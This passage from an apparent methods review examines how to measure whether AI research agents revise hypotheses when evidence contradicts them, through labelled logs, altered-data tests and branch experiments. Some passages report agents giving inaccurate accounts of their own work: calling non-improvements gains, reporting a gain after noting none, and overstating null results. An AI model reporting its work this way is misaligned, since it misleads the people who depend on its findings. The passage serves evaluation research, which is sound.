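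An agent can score worse on some of these rates just by doing more work. A log is counted in the evidence non-uptake row if the agent leaves even one result unused. An agent that overlooks one result in ten, at random, will miss at least one in 88% of logs with 20 results but in only 41% of logs with five. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls, and it has the highest rate in that row.

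The labelling rules may inflate the rate further. Under them, every tool result counts as evidence, including a message confirming that a file was saved, which the agent can safely ignore. That might be why agents left evidence unused more often in the procedural domains (82%) than in the domains where they had to find something hidden (60%). Ríos-García and colleagues interpret the similar patterns across domains as a sign that agents don't adapt their reasoning to the task. But a known procedure often calls for no revision, so in the procedural domains a log without revisions doesn't indicate poor reasoning.

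GPT-OSS-120B has the fewest unrepaired contradictions of the three models, but this may partly reflect how little it tested. It left claims untested in 72% of its logs, and an agent that tests little will rarely encounter a contradiction.

### Whether the scaffold makes a difference

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone will not fix these failures. They base this partly on a statistical model that predicts whether a run succeeds. The language model's reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the statistical model explained. The environment and the scope of the task accounted for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

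However, the 1.5% measures task success, and an agent can succeed without revising anything. All the labelled logs came from ReAct, so they provide no evidence on whether the other scaffold changes how often agents revise. Both scaffolds were minimal, and neither kept a registry of hypotheses. More elaborate scaffolds seem to affect revision. Yu and colleagues' hypothesis tree reduced failures to revise, and Takahara and Mizoguchi's protocol made the agent record its belief updates.

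Ríos-García and colleagues also tried giving agents a better start. They chose tasks on which agents succeeded between 20% and 80% of the time. They then inserted part of the log of an earlier successful or failed run into a new agent's history, as if the new agent had done that work itself. The inserted part was either the first one or two steps or all but the last one or two. The scaffold reran the tool calls so that the agent continued from a real state of the environment.

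When the task was to train a machine-learning model, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate, and steps from failed runs made little difference. When the task was to identify a molecule or the ions in a solution, only a nearly complete log of a successful run helped. A nearly complete log of a failed run cut the success rate on these tasks to 12% or less.

That last result is the most relevant to revision, because the agent takes over a line of work that is going wrong and seldom succeeds. The researchers attribute this to the agent anchoring on the earlier reasoning. Another possible cause, at least in the ion task, is that the repeated steps use up the limited sample, leaving too little to test another idea. The researchers report success rates for these runs but no labels. Their abstract states that the reasoning patterns persist even when agents receive nearly complete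 successful logs, which goes further than the success rates show.

### Twenty-six per cent of which logs?

The 26% is a share of all the labelled logs, including those in which no result went against the agent's hypothesis and the agent had no reason to revise it. The other 74% therefore includes runs in which the agent carried out a known procedure correctly or guessed right the first time.

Later accounts blur this. Science News, which puts the number of labelled tasks at 619, reports that agents "successfully used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26 percent of the time". *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as "refutation rarely triggering revision", and Yu and colleagues cite the study for "limited revision after refutation". A reader would take all three to mean that agents met refutations and usually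 failed to respond, which the 26% figure can't establish.

Suppose two agents each produce 100 logs, and each revises its hypothesis after a contradiction in 26 of them. If 40 of the first agent's logs contain a contradiction, its revision rate is 26 out of 40, or 65%. If 90 of the second agent's logs contain one, its rate is 26 out of 90, or 29%. Both agents would score 26% if the rate were calculated over all 100 logs, even though the first revises its hypothesis more than twice as often when a result contradicts it.

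Ríos-García and colleagues don't report how many logs contained a contradiction, but the rates of unrepaired contradiction allow a rough estimate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in 41% of logs and left a contradiction unrepaired in 23%. If no log had both, 64% of its logs contained a contradiction, and it revised in about 64% of those (41 of 64). But one log can contain both, as the invented one does. If every log with an unrepaired contradiction also contained a revision, the agent revised at least once in every log that contained a contradiction.

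| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all logs with a refutation-driven revision | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Share of contradicted logs with a revision, if no log had both patterns | 64% | 47% | 62% |
| The same share, if the patterns overlapped as much as possible | 100% | 88% | 100% |

By these estimates, Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised after a refutation in three times as many logs as GPT-OSS-120B. But if no log had both patterns, the two models revised at nearly the same rate when a result contradicted their hypotheses, and they differed mainly in how often they got such a result.

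Since 71% of logs had no revision, 29% had at least one. A refutation-driven revision appeared in 26% of logs, so agents that revised a hypothesis nearly always did so at least once in response to evidence.

The estimates in the table are probably too high. If an agent responds to a contradiction by proposing a competing hypothesis without updating the old one, the log may count as neither revised nor unrepaired. Both patterns also depend on the labeller noticing the contradiction.

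The models are also old. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B date from 2025, and the version of GPT-4o dates from 2024. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scored newer models with a measure that uses the right denominator, the number of research ideas that evidence contradicted. It compiles a run log into a graph, finds these ideas, and computes the share that the agent resolved, excluding contradictions that the agent traced to a broken run. A log with no contradicted ideas gets no score, and a log with fewer than five gets counts but no rate.

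On tasks that gave an agent ten hours to improve a small language model, GPT-5.6 resolved an average of 43% of its contradicted ideas per run, GPT-5.5 resolved 56%, Kimi K3 62% and GLM-5.2 67%. Each average covers between five and twelve runs. Only one Claude Fable 5 run had enough contradicted ideas to score, and it resolved 60% of them. No Claude Opus 5 run had enough.

Shi and colleagues count a failed idea as "resolved" if the agent repaired it and a later run passed, or if the agent stated why it failed. This is different from "revised". An agent gets credit for naming a cause it never checks, even though that explanation may be a rationalisation. If it drops the idea and says only that it didn't work, it gets no credit, even if dropping the idea was correct.

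### Contradictions that the labels miss

The labelling model in the study by Ríos-García and colleagues had to rely on the text of the log, without outside knowledge. It could easily record a contradiction that the agent pointed out, but it would probably miss one that the agent hadn't noticed if recognizing it required some knowledge of chemistry. The log would then be left out of the denominator, so the agent would look better because it had missed the contradiction.

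The labeller also read each log in overlapping windows of 20 messages. Two messages more than 20 apart never appear in the same window, so the labeller could have missed the link between a result and a much later change of mind, which would make agents look worse.

Gogleva and colleagues avoided both problems by inventing gene networks for which they could calculate the result of every experiment. Each task used a network of 20 genes with one hidden fault, such as a gene fixed at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block gene activity and observe three traits, and then had to name the fault. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, each worked on 60 networks. In 43 of these, at least one rival fault also fitted the initial observations, but an available experiment could rule it out.

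In 91% of the sessions on those 43 networks, the agent ran such an experiment before giving its diagnosis, but it named the right fault in only 30% of those sessions. Agents had time to use the evidence, as they typically ran another 16 experiments after first seeing it. In one session, the agent tested a gene called G008 in three different ways, and each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran 14 more experiments and still gave G008 as the fault.

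The 30% figure is the rate of correct diagnosis, not of revision. An experiment that rules out a rival hypothesis contradicts the agent only if the agent believed that hypothesis. But the design shows how an evaluator can establish what evidence an agent had without relying on the agent to report it.

Gogleva and colleagues then looked for where the reasoning failed. They showed the models single results that contradicted an assigned hypothesis, along with what that hypothesis and a rival each predicted. Six of the seven models revised every time, and DeepSeek V3 revised 94% of the time. Given a complete log and each hypothesis's prediction for every experiment, the models picked the right hypothesis 88% to 100% of the time. When they had to work out the predictions themselves, the range fell to 51% to 74%.

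So these models could revise their hypotheses, but they often failed to work out what each hypothesis predicted, and without that they couldn't identify a result as a contradiction. A labeller that relies on the agent's own account would find few contradictions in such a log and might conclude that the agent had nothing to revise.

An agent can also mistake a bad result for a good one. Shi and colleagues checked agents' verdicts against the logged results of attempts to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that agents called improvements beat the best earlier result. An assessor who accepted those verdicts would count most of the failures as support.

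Choosing which logs to read can also bias the count. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model read 95 failed runs in full, mostly by teams of agents answering questions. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. In 60 of those, no agent acted on the evidence: in 41 no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. The 68 runs with contradicting evidence are the right denominator, but the sample excludes any run in which an agent noticed its error, corrected it and succeeded. If there were such runs, the rate of response across all runs must be higher.

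### Counting contradictions first

An assessor should count the contradictions with the agent's interpretations hidden. The assessor first lists each hypothesis with the result it predicted, using the registry entry if there is one and what the agent wrote before the test if not. The assessor then goes through the action record and marks every result that contradicts a prediction or an assumption on which a test depended. A result with a likelihood ratio close to 1 doesn't count as a contradiction.

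The next step is to follow each contradiction to the end of the log and record how the agent responded. It may have revised the hypothesis and changed its experiments to match. It may have checked an assumption that could explain the result, which is legitimate but isn't revision. It may have acknowledged the result and carried on, or never mentioned it. The last two need separate counts because they call for different remedies. An agent that never mentions a contradiction may not have recognised it, as in the gene networks, while one that acknowledges it and carries on has recognised it but failed to act on it.

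The invented log contains three contradictions.

| Step | What the result contradicts | What the agent does | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The predicted gain on long documents | Limits the claim to very long documents and tests that | Revised |
| 7 | The predicted gain on very long documents | Notes the missing gain, starts a check, then reports a gain anyway | Acknowledged and carried on |
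| 10 | The assumption that the change took effect | Nothing | Never mentioned |

A search for patterns would place this log among the 26% that contain a refutation-driven revision, but the agent revised its hypothesis after only one of three contradictions. The assessor should report both the number of contradictions and the number that led to a revision, and give no rate for a log without contradictions.

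To catch premature abandonment, the assessor also has to count revisions that did not follow a contradiction. Gogleva and colleagues included 43 results that could not separate the two hypotheses, because their predictions differed by less than the measurement noise. Depending on the model, 5 to 13 of these results led it to abandon the hypothesis it had been told to hold.

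## Changing the evidence to see whether the conclusion follows

A run log can show that an agent loaded the right data, ran a suitable analysis and gave the answer the analysis supports, but not whether it would have answered differently if the data had been different. The agent may have known the answer from its training, or reached it by ruling out the alternatives. To find out, the assessor has to change the data and run the agent again.

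Zhang and Li (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, changed the evidence behind questions about gene activity in individual cells. One question asked which of four genes was the marker used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in the human hamstring tendon. The correct answer was PECAM1. Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the dataset and gave the question to an agent running Claude Opus 5.5. The agent noticed that the gene was missing and still answered PECAM1, as "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

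### Two agents with the same log

Zhang and Li prove that no way of scoring a single run can rule this out. For any run on the original data, E, there could be two agents that produce exactly the same tool calls, tool outputs and final answer on E, but differ on an altered dataset, T(E), which supports another answer. On T(E), the first agent changes its answer to match the data and the second keeps its old one, so only the first agent's answer depends on the data. A grader that sees only the run on E must give both agents the same score, because their logs and answers are identical. This is true however careful the grader is and however much reasoning the agents write down.

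In *ReplayLens*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built pairs of small programs that read a list of past actions with their scores and then chose an action. One program in each pair added up the scores for each action, and the other processed the list in order. Both made identical choices on the original lists. The researchers then rearranged the lists, keeping each score with its action. The programs that added up scores never changed their choices, while those that processed the list in order changed between 54% and 80% of theirs, depending on the pair.

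The proof shows that both kinds of agent could produce the same log, not that both kinds are equally common. So a log in which the agent computes and cites the relevant statistic is still some evidence that it used the data. The same argument limits what altered data can show, because two agents could respond the same way to every version an assessor tries and differ on the next one.

### Building the altered data

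The assessor first sets a reference statistic, a calculation that determines which answer the data support. For the PECAM1 question, the statistic is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells, and the data support the gene with the highest value. Zhang and Li registered each statistic in advance. They dropped four questions because the original data did not support the benchmark's answer.

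They then made three altered versions of the data for each question.

| Version | Edit for the PECAM1 question | Answer the data support | Sound response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null | Shuffle the cells and genes, and rename the cells and donors | PECAM1 | Keep the answer |
| Withdrawn | Delete PECAM1 | None | Say that the data cannot decide |
| Reversed | Swap the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell | PAX7 | Answer PAX7 |

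Zhang and Li verified each edit by recalculating the statistic on every altered file, including the raw counts. They also had to remove traces of the editing. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name left in the header of a compressed file. The data files also came with precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original values. They passed every version, including the original, through one program that removed the summaries and standardised the headers, so that formatting would not distinguish the original from the edited versions.

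Finally, they ran the same agent on every version with the same prompt, each time in a fresh workspace without web access. In another condition, the agent received the question and some background but no data.

### Scoring a set of runs

Invariance is the share of cases in which the agent gives the same answer on the null version as on the original. The assessor compares this share with how often two runs on the original data agree, because a model's answers vary by chance.

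When the data are reversed, responsiveness is the share of runs in which the agent gives the newly supported answer. When the data are withdrawn, it is the share of runs in which the agent either changes its answer or states that the data cannot support one.

Evidence-grounded accuracy, or EGA, combines correctness with both kinds of responsiveness. Write a(E) for the agent's answer on the original data, c for the correct answer there and c′ for the answer that the reversed data support. Then

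EGA = P[a(E) = c, and (a(withdrawn) ≠ a(E) or the agent says the data cannot decide), and a(reversed) = c′].

A strict version gives no credit for merely changing the answer after withdrawal. The agent has to say that the data cannot decide.

Suppose an agent reads the scores of four attention mechanisms, A to D, and has to name the best. B is best in the original data. The withdrawn version omits B's scores, and the reversed version swaps the scores of B and C. The table shows five invented sets of runs.

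| Set | Original | Null | Withdrawn | Reversed | Counts towards EGA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | Cannot tell | C | Yes |
| 2 | B | B | B | C | No |
| 3 | B | B | B | B | No |
| 4 | B | B | D | C | Yes, but not towards the strict version |
| 5 | C | B | C | C | No |

The agent is right on the original data in four of the five sets, so its accuracy is 80%. Its invariance is also 80%, because its answer changes on the null version only in set 5. It responds to withdrawal in sets 1 and 4 (40%) and gives the newly supported answer in every set except set 3 (80%). Its EGA is 40%, or 20% on the strict version.

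In set 3, the agent behaves as though it knew the answer beforehand. In set 2, it follows the scores when they change but still picks B when B's scores are missing, perhaps because the other three did badly. In set 5, the agent says C both times, so it only appears to follow the reversal. The measure requires a correct original answer to exclude such cases.

### Results on 18 questions

Zhang and Li took their main questions from BAISBench, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions based on published single-cell studies. A single statistic could decide 22 of its 193 questions, and 18 of them remained after the four exclusions. The researchers ran three Claude models in Claude Code and two GPT-5.6 models in Codex CLI three times per version, and Biomni, a biomedical agent, once per version.

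| Agent | Correct with data | Correct without data | Followed the reversal | EGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni with Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | Not run | 67% | 39% |

On average, the three Claude Code agents were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it, but their EGA was 41%. When the evidence was reversed, they changed their answer to match in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Chance variation does not explain the changed answers, because answers on the null version matched the original 98% of the time, the same rate as for repeated runs on the same data.

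When Zhang and Li withdrew the evidence, the Claude agents said in 35% of runs that the data were not enough to decide the question. In 84% of those runs, they still gave the original answer. The benchmark's score and the model graders that Zhang and Li tested mostly rewarded agents for keeping that answer.

Haiku had the lowest accuracy and the highest EGA, partly because it often changed its answer when evidence was withdrawn without saying that evidence was missing. On the strict version, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. The ranking is uncertain because there were so few questions. The 95% interval for the rate of following a reversal is 39% to 80% for Opus and 52% to 91% for Haiku.

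The 41% also understates how much the agents used the data. If one of four well-known marker genes is missing and the other three belong to other cell types, an agent that has to choose can reasonably pick the missing one, but EGA counts that as a failure. The reversal rate is easier to interpret because the reversed data do support one of the options.

### Hiding the gene names

One explanation is that the agents' prior knowledge overrode the data. To test this, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in the text and data of ten of the questions with meaningless identifiers. The evidence stayed the same, but the models could no longer recognise the genes. The table gives averages for the Claude agents.

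| Ten gene questions | With gene names | With names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without data | 87% | 27% |
| Correct with data | 94% | 91% |
| Followed the reversal | 58% | 93% |
| EGA | 39% | 69% |

The agents could evidently do the analysis, since they remained accurate when they had to rely on the data. With the names hidden, they nearly always followed the reversal. The GPT-5.6 agents also followed it more often when the names were hidden, with rates rising from 53% for both models to 93% for Sol and 87% for Terra.

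Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro, where the models could recall little from memory. The Claude agents seldom got these right, but their answers changed in line with the reversed data 53% of the time, about as often as repeated runs on unchanged data agreed with each other (47%).

A comparison among the named runs gives the explanation less support. If knowing the answer makes an agent hold on to it, agents should follow fewer reversals on questions they can answer without data. Instead, they followed 62% of reversals on questions they had answered correctly without data and 57% on questions they had answered wrongly. The experiment with hidden names is better evidence because it changes what the agent can recall while keeping the questions the same.

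Chauhan (2026), in *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, also tested agents on data that contradicted familiar knowledge, using simulated worlds with altered physical laws. In one world, drag grew with speed to the power of 1.6 rather than linearly. An agent fitted an exponent of about 1.54 but reported the familiar linear law because it was simpler. Yet in a world with altered gravity, the agent recovered the unfamiliar exponent in four of five trials. Chauhan had completed only two of the matching trials with familiar laws, too few to show how much familiarity mattered.

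### Distrusting odd data

An agent may be right to distrust data that contradict well-established biology. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that PECAM1, rather than PAX7, marks endothelial cells, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that someone swapped the two columns. The reversed data are about 100 times less likely if PECAM1 is the marker, so they lower the odds on PECAM1 from 999 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The agent should keep its answer and report that the data contradict it. The question also asked which marker researchers had used, and swapping the columns does not change that.

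Hiding the gene names cannot show whether this explanation is right or the agent wrongly let prior knowledge override the data. An agent that cannot recognise the genes cannot apply its prior knowledge of them, but it also has no reason to find the reversed values odd.

Zhang and Li give two reasons to doubt that distrust explains most of the failures. First, in most runs where the agent kept its original answer, it never mentioned a conflict. Second, agents were only slightly more likely to follow reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of different cells (67%).

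The second reason is weak because it rests on only seven questions. The Claude agents followed every reversal on four of them, most on a fifth and none on the other two. Zhang and Li note that two of the seven questions allow a second defensible analysis. When those are excluded, the rate of following reversals is 80%, compared with 58% for the 11 questions about gene activity. Distrust would produce such a difference, but five questions are too few to establish it.

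The agents did express distrust of the data in some runs. When Zhang and Li moved the activity of a gene called RHO from rod cells in the eye to cone cells, Sonnet concluded that "the RHO column looks mis-annotated" and answered from known biology. An assessor can credit such a response if the agent reports the conflict and checks for an error. The assessor should also see how often the agent rejects sound data. *When Tools Lie* (2026), a study of mathematical agents given an incorrect tool result, measures both these false alarms and whether agents catch the error.

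### Adding an option to abstain

The multiple-choice format also forced agents to commit to an answer. Zhang and Li repeated the test with an extra option stating that the data were insufficient. The Claude agents never chose this option on the original data, but they chose it in 57% of runs on withdrawn data. The original answer's share of the credit on withdrawn data fell from 77% to 31%. In one case, Sonnet had noticed that a gene was missing and answered from prior knowledge, but it abstained on the same data when given the extra option.

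Forced choice therefore explains much of the failure to respond to withdrawn evidence. It explains less of the failure to follow reversed evidence, where credit for the original answer fell only from 30% to 21%. The extra option may also have prompted agents to consider whether the data were sufficient, and they would get no such prompt in an open-ended research project.

### Reversing which variant wins

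For a machine-learning experiment, the assessor can change the results an agent reads before it draws a conclusion. Suppose a new attention mechanism beat the old one by 2 points of accuracy on 20,000 questions. The reference statistic is that difference, with its standard error. The null version shuffles the questions and renames the runs, which leaves the difference unchanged. The reversed version swaps the two models' results, so that the new mechanism loses by 2 points.

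To remove the evidence, the assessor should keep only 50 of the questions, which leaves a standard error of about 10 points and almost no evidence either way. Setting the two scores equal would not do this, because equal scores support the claim that the change adds nothing.

The exchange must cover everything that reveals the winner, including individual answers, plots, saved models, commit messages and the agent's earlier notes. If the agent can retrain the models, its new results will contradict the edited ones, but the assessor can prevent this by serving all results from a prepared table. For a well-known technique such as Mixup, the assessor should also run a version with neutral names, because the agent may remember which variant usually wins.

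Xu and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The model read a log of 24 past experiments, each giving a strategy for choosing training data and the score it achieved, and then chose among four strategies. Its choices changed when the researchers swapped which scores belonged to which strategies, but not when they moved whole records to new positions, keeping each score with its strategy. Moving the records checked whether the model simply favoured whatever came first, which could also make its choices change after a swap. The researchers also called the model twice on each version of the log and subtracted the disagreement between identical calls.

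A test that only adds misleading evidence is harder to interpret. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) gave a false analysis of the data to AIDE, a GPT-5-mini-based agent that writes and improves machine-learning code. AIDE acknowledged the analysis in 21% of cases, and its choice of input features was affected in 5%. But an agent should ignore a false analysis, and AIDE's standard prompts told it not to do exploratory analysis. Au and colleagues did not run a matching test with a correct analysis, so their result does not show whether AIDE used good judgement or was inattentive.

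### Changing the evidence midway through a run

Zhang and Li's study compared separate runs, which shows whether different data lead an agent to different conclusions. Each run started afresh, so an agent that answered PECAM1 in one run and PAX7 in the next was not revising its first answer, which it could no longer see. The runs were also short, with a median of 30 seconds for a Claude agent on the original data. An agent could pass this test and still hold on to a hypothesis it had spent hours developing.

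To test for a change of mind, the assessor has to keep the agent's history the same and change the next result. Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.6 in the attention change and a 10% chance of a bug, and its first test, on 5,000 questions, shows a 2-point gain. Its belief should rise to 0.91. The assessor saves the run there and continues it several times in each of two branches. In the control branch, a second test on 20,000 fresh questions shows the same gain, and the belief should rise above 0.99. In the other branch, the second test shows no gain, and the belief should fall to 0.13.

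The assessor then compares the agent's recorded beliefs and next experiments in the two branches. If the agent keeps or drops the change equally often in both, the reversal did not affect that decision. The assessor can avoid inventing results by choosing a change that has no real benefit and starting the agent on a subset of questions where the change happened to do well. The agent's own later tests will then agree with the second result.

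Saving and restoring a run can change what happens next, even if nothing is edited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, restored a test environment with randomly failing tools from 24 saved states, using a fixed program in place of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of 24 states when 5% of tool calls failed and in 20 of 24 when 20% failed. The saved states had omitted the random number generator's position in its sequence, and restoring that position removed every difference. An assessor should therefore compare a restored run with the original before changing anything. *ReplayRCA* (2026) includes a similar control, in which one branch replays the agent's original action at the point where another branch receives a different one.

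No published study appears to have reversed the evidence in this way midway through a machine-learning research run, but researchers have done so in simpler tasks. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the Blicket test in which two particular objects together initially switched on a machine. After three activations, the rule changed without notice so that a different object worked alone. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no special scaffold, the agent found the new rule in 79 of the 81 runs in which the researchers counted it as having seen later evidence. When the new rule required three objects together, the agent succeeded in 22 of 30 runs. In the eight failures, it named all five objects, so it had given up the old rule without finding the new one.

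Alderete and colleagues separately counted runs in which the agent answered before seeing any evidence of the change, because it had no reason to revise. But they identified these runs by the number of activations, so the group would also include an agent that saw the old pair fail, never activated the machine again and gave the old answer. With the easier rule, the group contained 12 of the 110 runs, and any that involved persistence would be missing from the 79 out of 81. Assessors should sort runs by whether the agent received a contradictory result, and should count the machine's failure to activate as one.

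Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, also compared branches with a control, but tested how agents chose tools rather than hypotheses. Partway through a session, the group of tools that had been working became unreliable without warning. When the newly reliable group was one that had never worked before, four models, including GPT-5.5, completed 39% to 87% of their turns. In the control branch, where nothing changed, they completed 80% to 100%.

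*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also inserted altered evidence partway through scientific problems, but the original answer remained correct, so an agent did well by resisting the new evidence. A test of revision instead needs later evidence that is sound.

Xu and colleagues came closest to this in an experiment-planning task. The agent began with a log in which the scores belonged to the wrong options, then received accurate new measurements as it worked. The altered scores changed which options it explored, and even with the new measurements, its final result was worse than when it began with the true log. However, the agent read the misleading results in a log rather than developing a hypothesis from its own experiments.

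## Judging when an agent should give up a line of work

An agent can reasonably keep testing an idea it thinks is probably false if the next test would take few resources, or drop one it thinks is probably true if pursuing it would take too many. The decision also depends on how strongly the agent believes the idea, what the next test could reveal and how much a success would be worth.

### Weighing the next step against its cost

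Let p be the chance that the next step ends with the agent confirming a real gain, G the value of that gain, and c the cost of the step, with G and c measured as shares of the budget. If the agent would otherwise drop the idea, the step is worth taking when

p × G > c.

Suppose the agent has tested its attention change on 1,250 questions, found no gain, and lowered its belief that the change works to 0.49. A test on 20,000 fresh questions would use 2% of its budget. The test has a 42% chance of showing a gain of at least 1 point, which would raise the belief to about 0.97, and a 58% chance of not showing one, which would lower it to about 0.15. Excluding false alarms, the chance of confirming a real gain is 41%. Quitting now is therefore premature unless a working change is worth less than about 5% of the budget. The table compares this with three other situations.

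| Situation | Belief | Next step | Cost | Chance of confirming a real gain | Worth it if a working change is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak null result | 0.49 | Test on 20,000 questions | 2% | 41% | 5% of the budget |
| Weak null result, expensive models | 0.49 | The same test | 60% | 41% | 1.5 times the budget |
| Precise null result, 10% bug chance | 0.13 | Inspect the code, and repeat the test if there is a bug | 0.1%, plus 2% if there is a bug | 13% | 4% of the budget |
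| Precise null result, 1% bug chance | 0.015 | Test again with the same code | 2% | 0.08% | 25 times the budget |

At 0.13 the agent should still inspect its code, because inspection takes little effort. With the expensive models, the agent can reasonably drop an idea that is about as likely to be true as false, but it should report the idea as untested, not refuted.

When the probability that the hypothesis is true has fallen to 0.015, an agent that keeps tuning is persisting with an idea it should drop. If the hypothesis is true despite the precise null result, there is a 97% chance that a bug hid the effect, and adjusting the learning rate will not fix a bug. Tuning can also produce a false success. A useless change has a 2.3% chance of showing a gain of 1 point or more on 20,000 questions, so an agent that tries 20 settings, each on fresh questions, has a 37% chance of seeing at least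 one such gain. If the agent suspects that the change works only at a different learning rate, it should treat that as a new hypothesis with its own prediction and test.

The cost of a step includes whatever else the agent could have done with the money. In the run Karpathy left going for two days, fewer than 3% of the changes helped. If new ideas succeed that rarely, retesting one at 0.49 is usually a better use of the budget than trying another. If the agent will finish with money left over, another test takes almost nothing away from its other work.

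### Reading the decision from the run log

The assessor should first establish whether the agent chose to stop, the budget ran out, or the scaffold ended the run. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for its next instruction and ended its turn after about 65 seconds. The run failed because nobody was there to reply, not because the agent misjudged any evidence.

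When the agent did choose to stop or carry on, the assessor can take four measures from the log.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Power of the test on which the agent dropped the idea | Calculate the chance that the test would have detected the predicted effect if it were real | Low power suggests premature abandonment |
| Spending after the deciding result | Find the result after which no further step was worth its cost, and add up what the agent then spent on the same idea | High spending suggests persistence |
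| Near-identical retries | Count successive attempts that change only minor settings and predict the same outcome | A long series suggests persistence |
| Substance of the next attempt | Compare the code and the prediction with those of the failed attempt | A new name for the same method suggests persistence |

If a useless change would pass the test 5% of the time, a 50-question test has about a 7% chance of detecting a real 2-point gain from the attention change. The chance rises to 26% with 1,250 questions and 99% with 20,000, provided the code works.

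One of Fei and colleagues' cases shows that a test can have low power without having a small sample. MiniMax-M3 tried to reproduce a method for guiding a robot's grasp, but it shrank the images from 4056 × 3040 pixels to 64 × 64 and trained for 12 passes through the data instead of 139. When the robot failed on all 50 test bins, the agent declared the hypothesis "falsified in its strong form", although the original paper had reported success rates of 82% to 91%. The agent listed the small images and short training as reasons for the gap. With those changes, the test was very unlikely to succeed even if the method worked.

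An agent can also drop a good method because of a fault in its own set-up. In another of these cases, GLM-5.2 was restoring damaged images with a strong pretrained model, which ran extremely slowly and then hung. The agent blamed a hardware incompatibility and switched to weaker models. The actual cause was leftover processes from jobs the agent had killed, as it had noted elsewhere in the same log.

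The assessor should choose the result that the judgment will rest on before reading what the agent did next. Otherwise it is easy to call an attempt stubborn because it failed, or patient because it worked. Counting retries also takes some care, because a noisy experiment may need five repeats with different random seeds. In a clearer case of persistence, Gemini 3.5 Flash tried 15 combinations of six constants in a controller and never tried a different kind of controller.

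Agents sometimes present an old idea as a new one. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that asks the agent to propose research directions without repeating rejected ones, even in different words. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted essentially the same rejected direction in two phrasings when run with the Hermes Agent scaffold, but proposed distinct directions with a simpler scaffold, Mini-SWE-Agent. This is only one task, but it is a reason to judge the substance of an attempt by what the agent does rather than by how the agent describes it.

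### Two unpublished papers, six days each

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents decide when to give up a line of work. The team took a central research question from each of two papers under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were not yet public, so an agent given the questions could not look up the findings. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agent's work as conference reviewers. The team calls this method a shadow evaluation.

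One question was whether a language model's persona can be split into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to build a detector that warns when TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, becomes less accurate on new data. The detector had to work without the correct answers for that data and use something specific to this kind of model.

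Claude Opus 4.8 worked on both questions in OpenClaw, a scaffold that can run models from different companies. For each question it had $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credits, and web access. It had five days, which the researchers extended to six, and it could check its spending and the time at any point. Agents in pilot runs had explored too little, so the researchers barred the agent from writing the paper for the first 48 hours unless a subagent (a separate model session started for one job) judged that it had explored enough.

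The agents did the engineering without human help, apart from one scaffold bug that the researchers had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders rejected both papers, scoring the persona paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1.

| | Persona question | Detector question |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Planned to evaluate three methods over about 42 hours | Considered six approaches |
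| When the agent settled | After 5 hours, on the first method | Within 14 hours, after rejecting all six |
| Weakness the grader saw | Hand-picked traits and little training data | A general claim drawn from a few failed signals |
| AI reviews of the drafts | The agent's own reviewer never accepted one | Ten rounds of revision, each ending in "weak reject" |
| Later change of direction | One new method, tried after the extension | None |
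| Model budget left | Nearly two-thirds | 59% |

Both agents started with their most ambitious hypothesis and gave it up within ten hours, after testing it on small, hand-picked or synthetic data. The persona agent tried to show that trained traits carry over to untrained behaviours, but dropped that claim after an early null result. Because the agents tested their boldest ideas first and used weak tests, they were left with the least interesting ones.

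After its six approaches failed, the detector agent went further and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, though it still had more than 100 hours available. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called this inference "a huge leap". Six failures lower the chance that a seventh approach will work, but they come nowhere near ruling it out.

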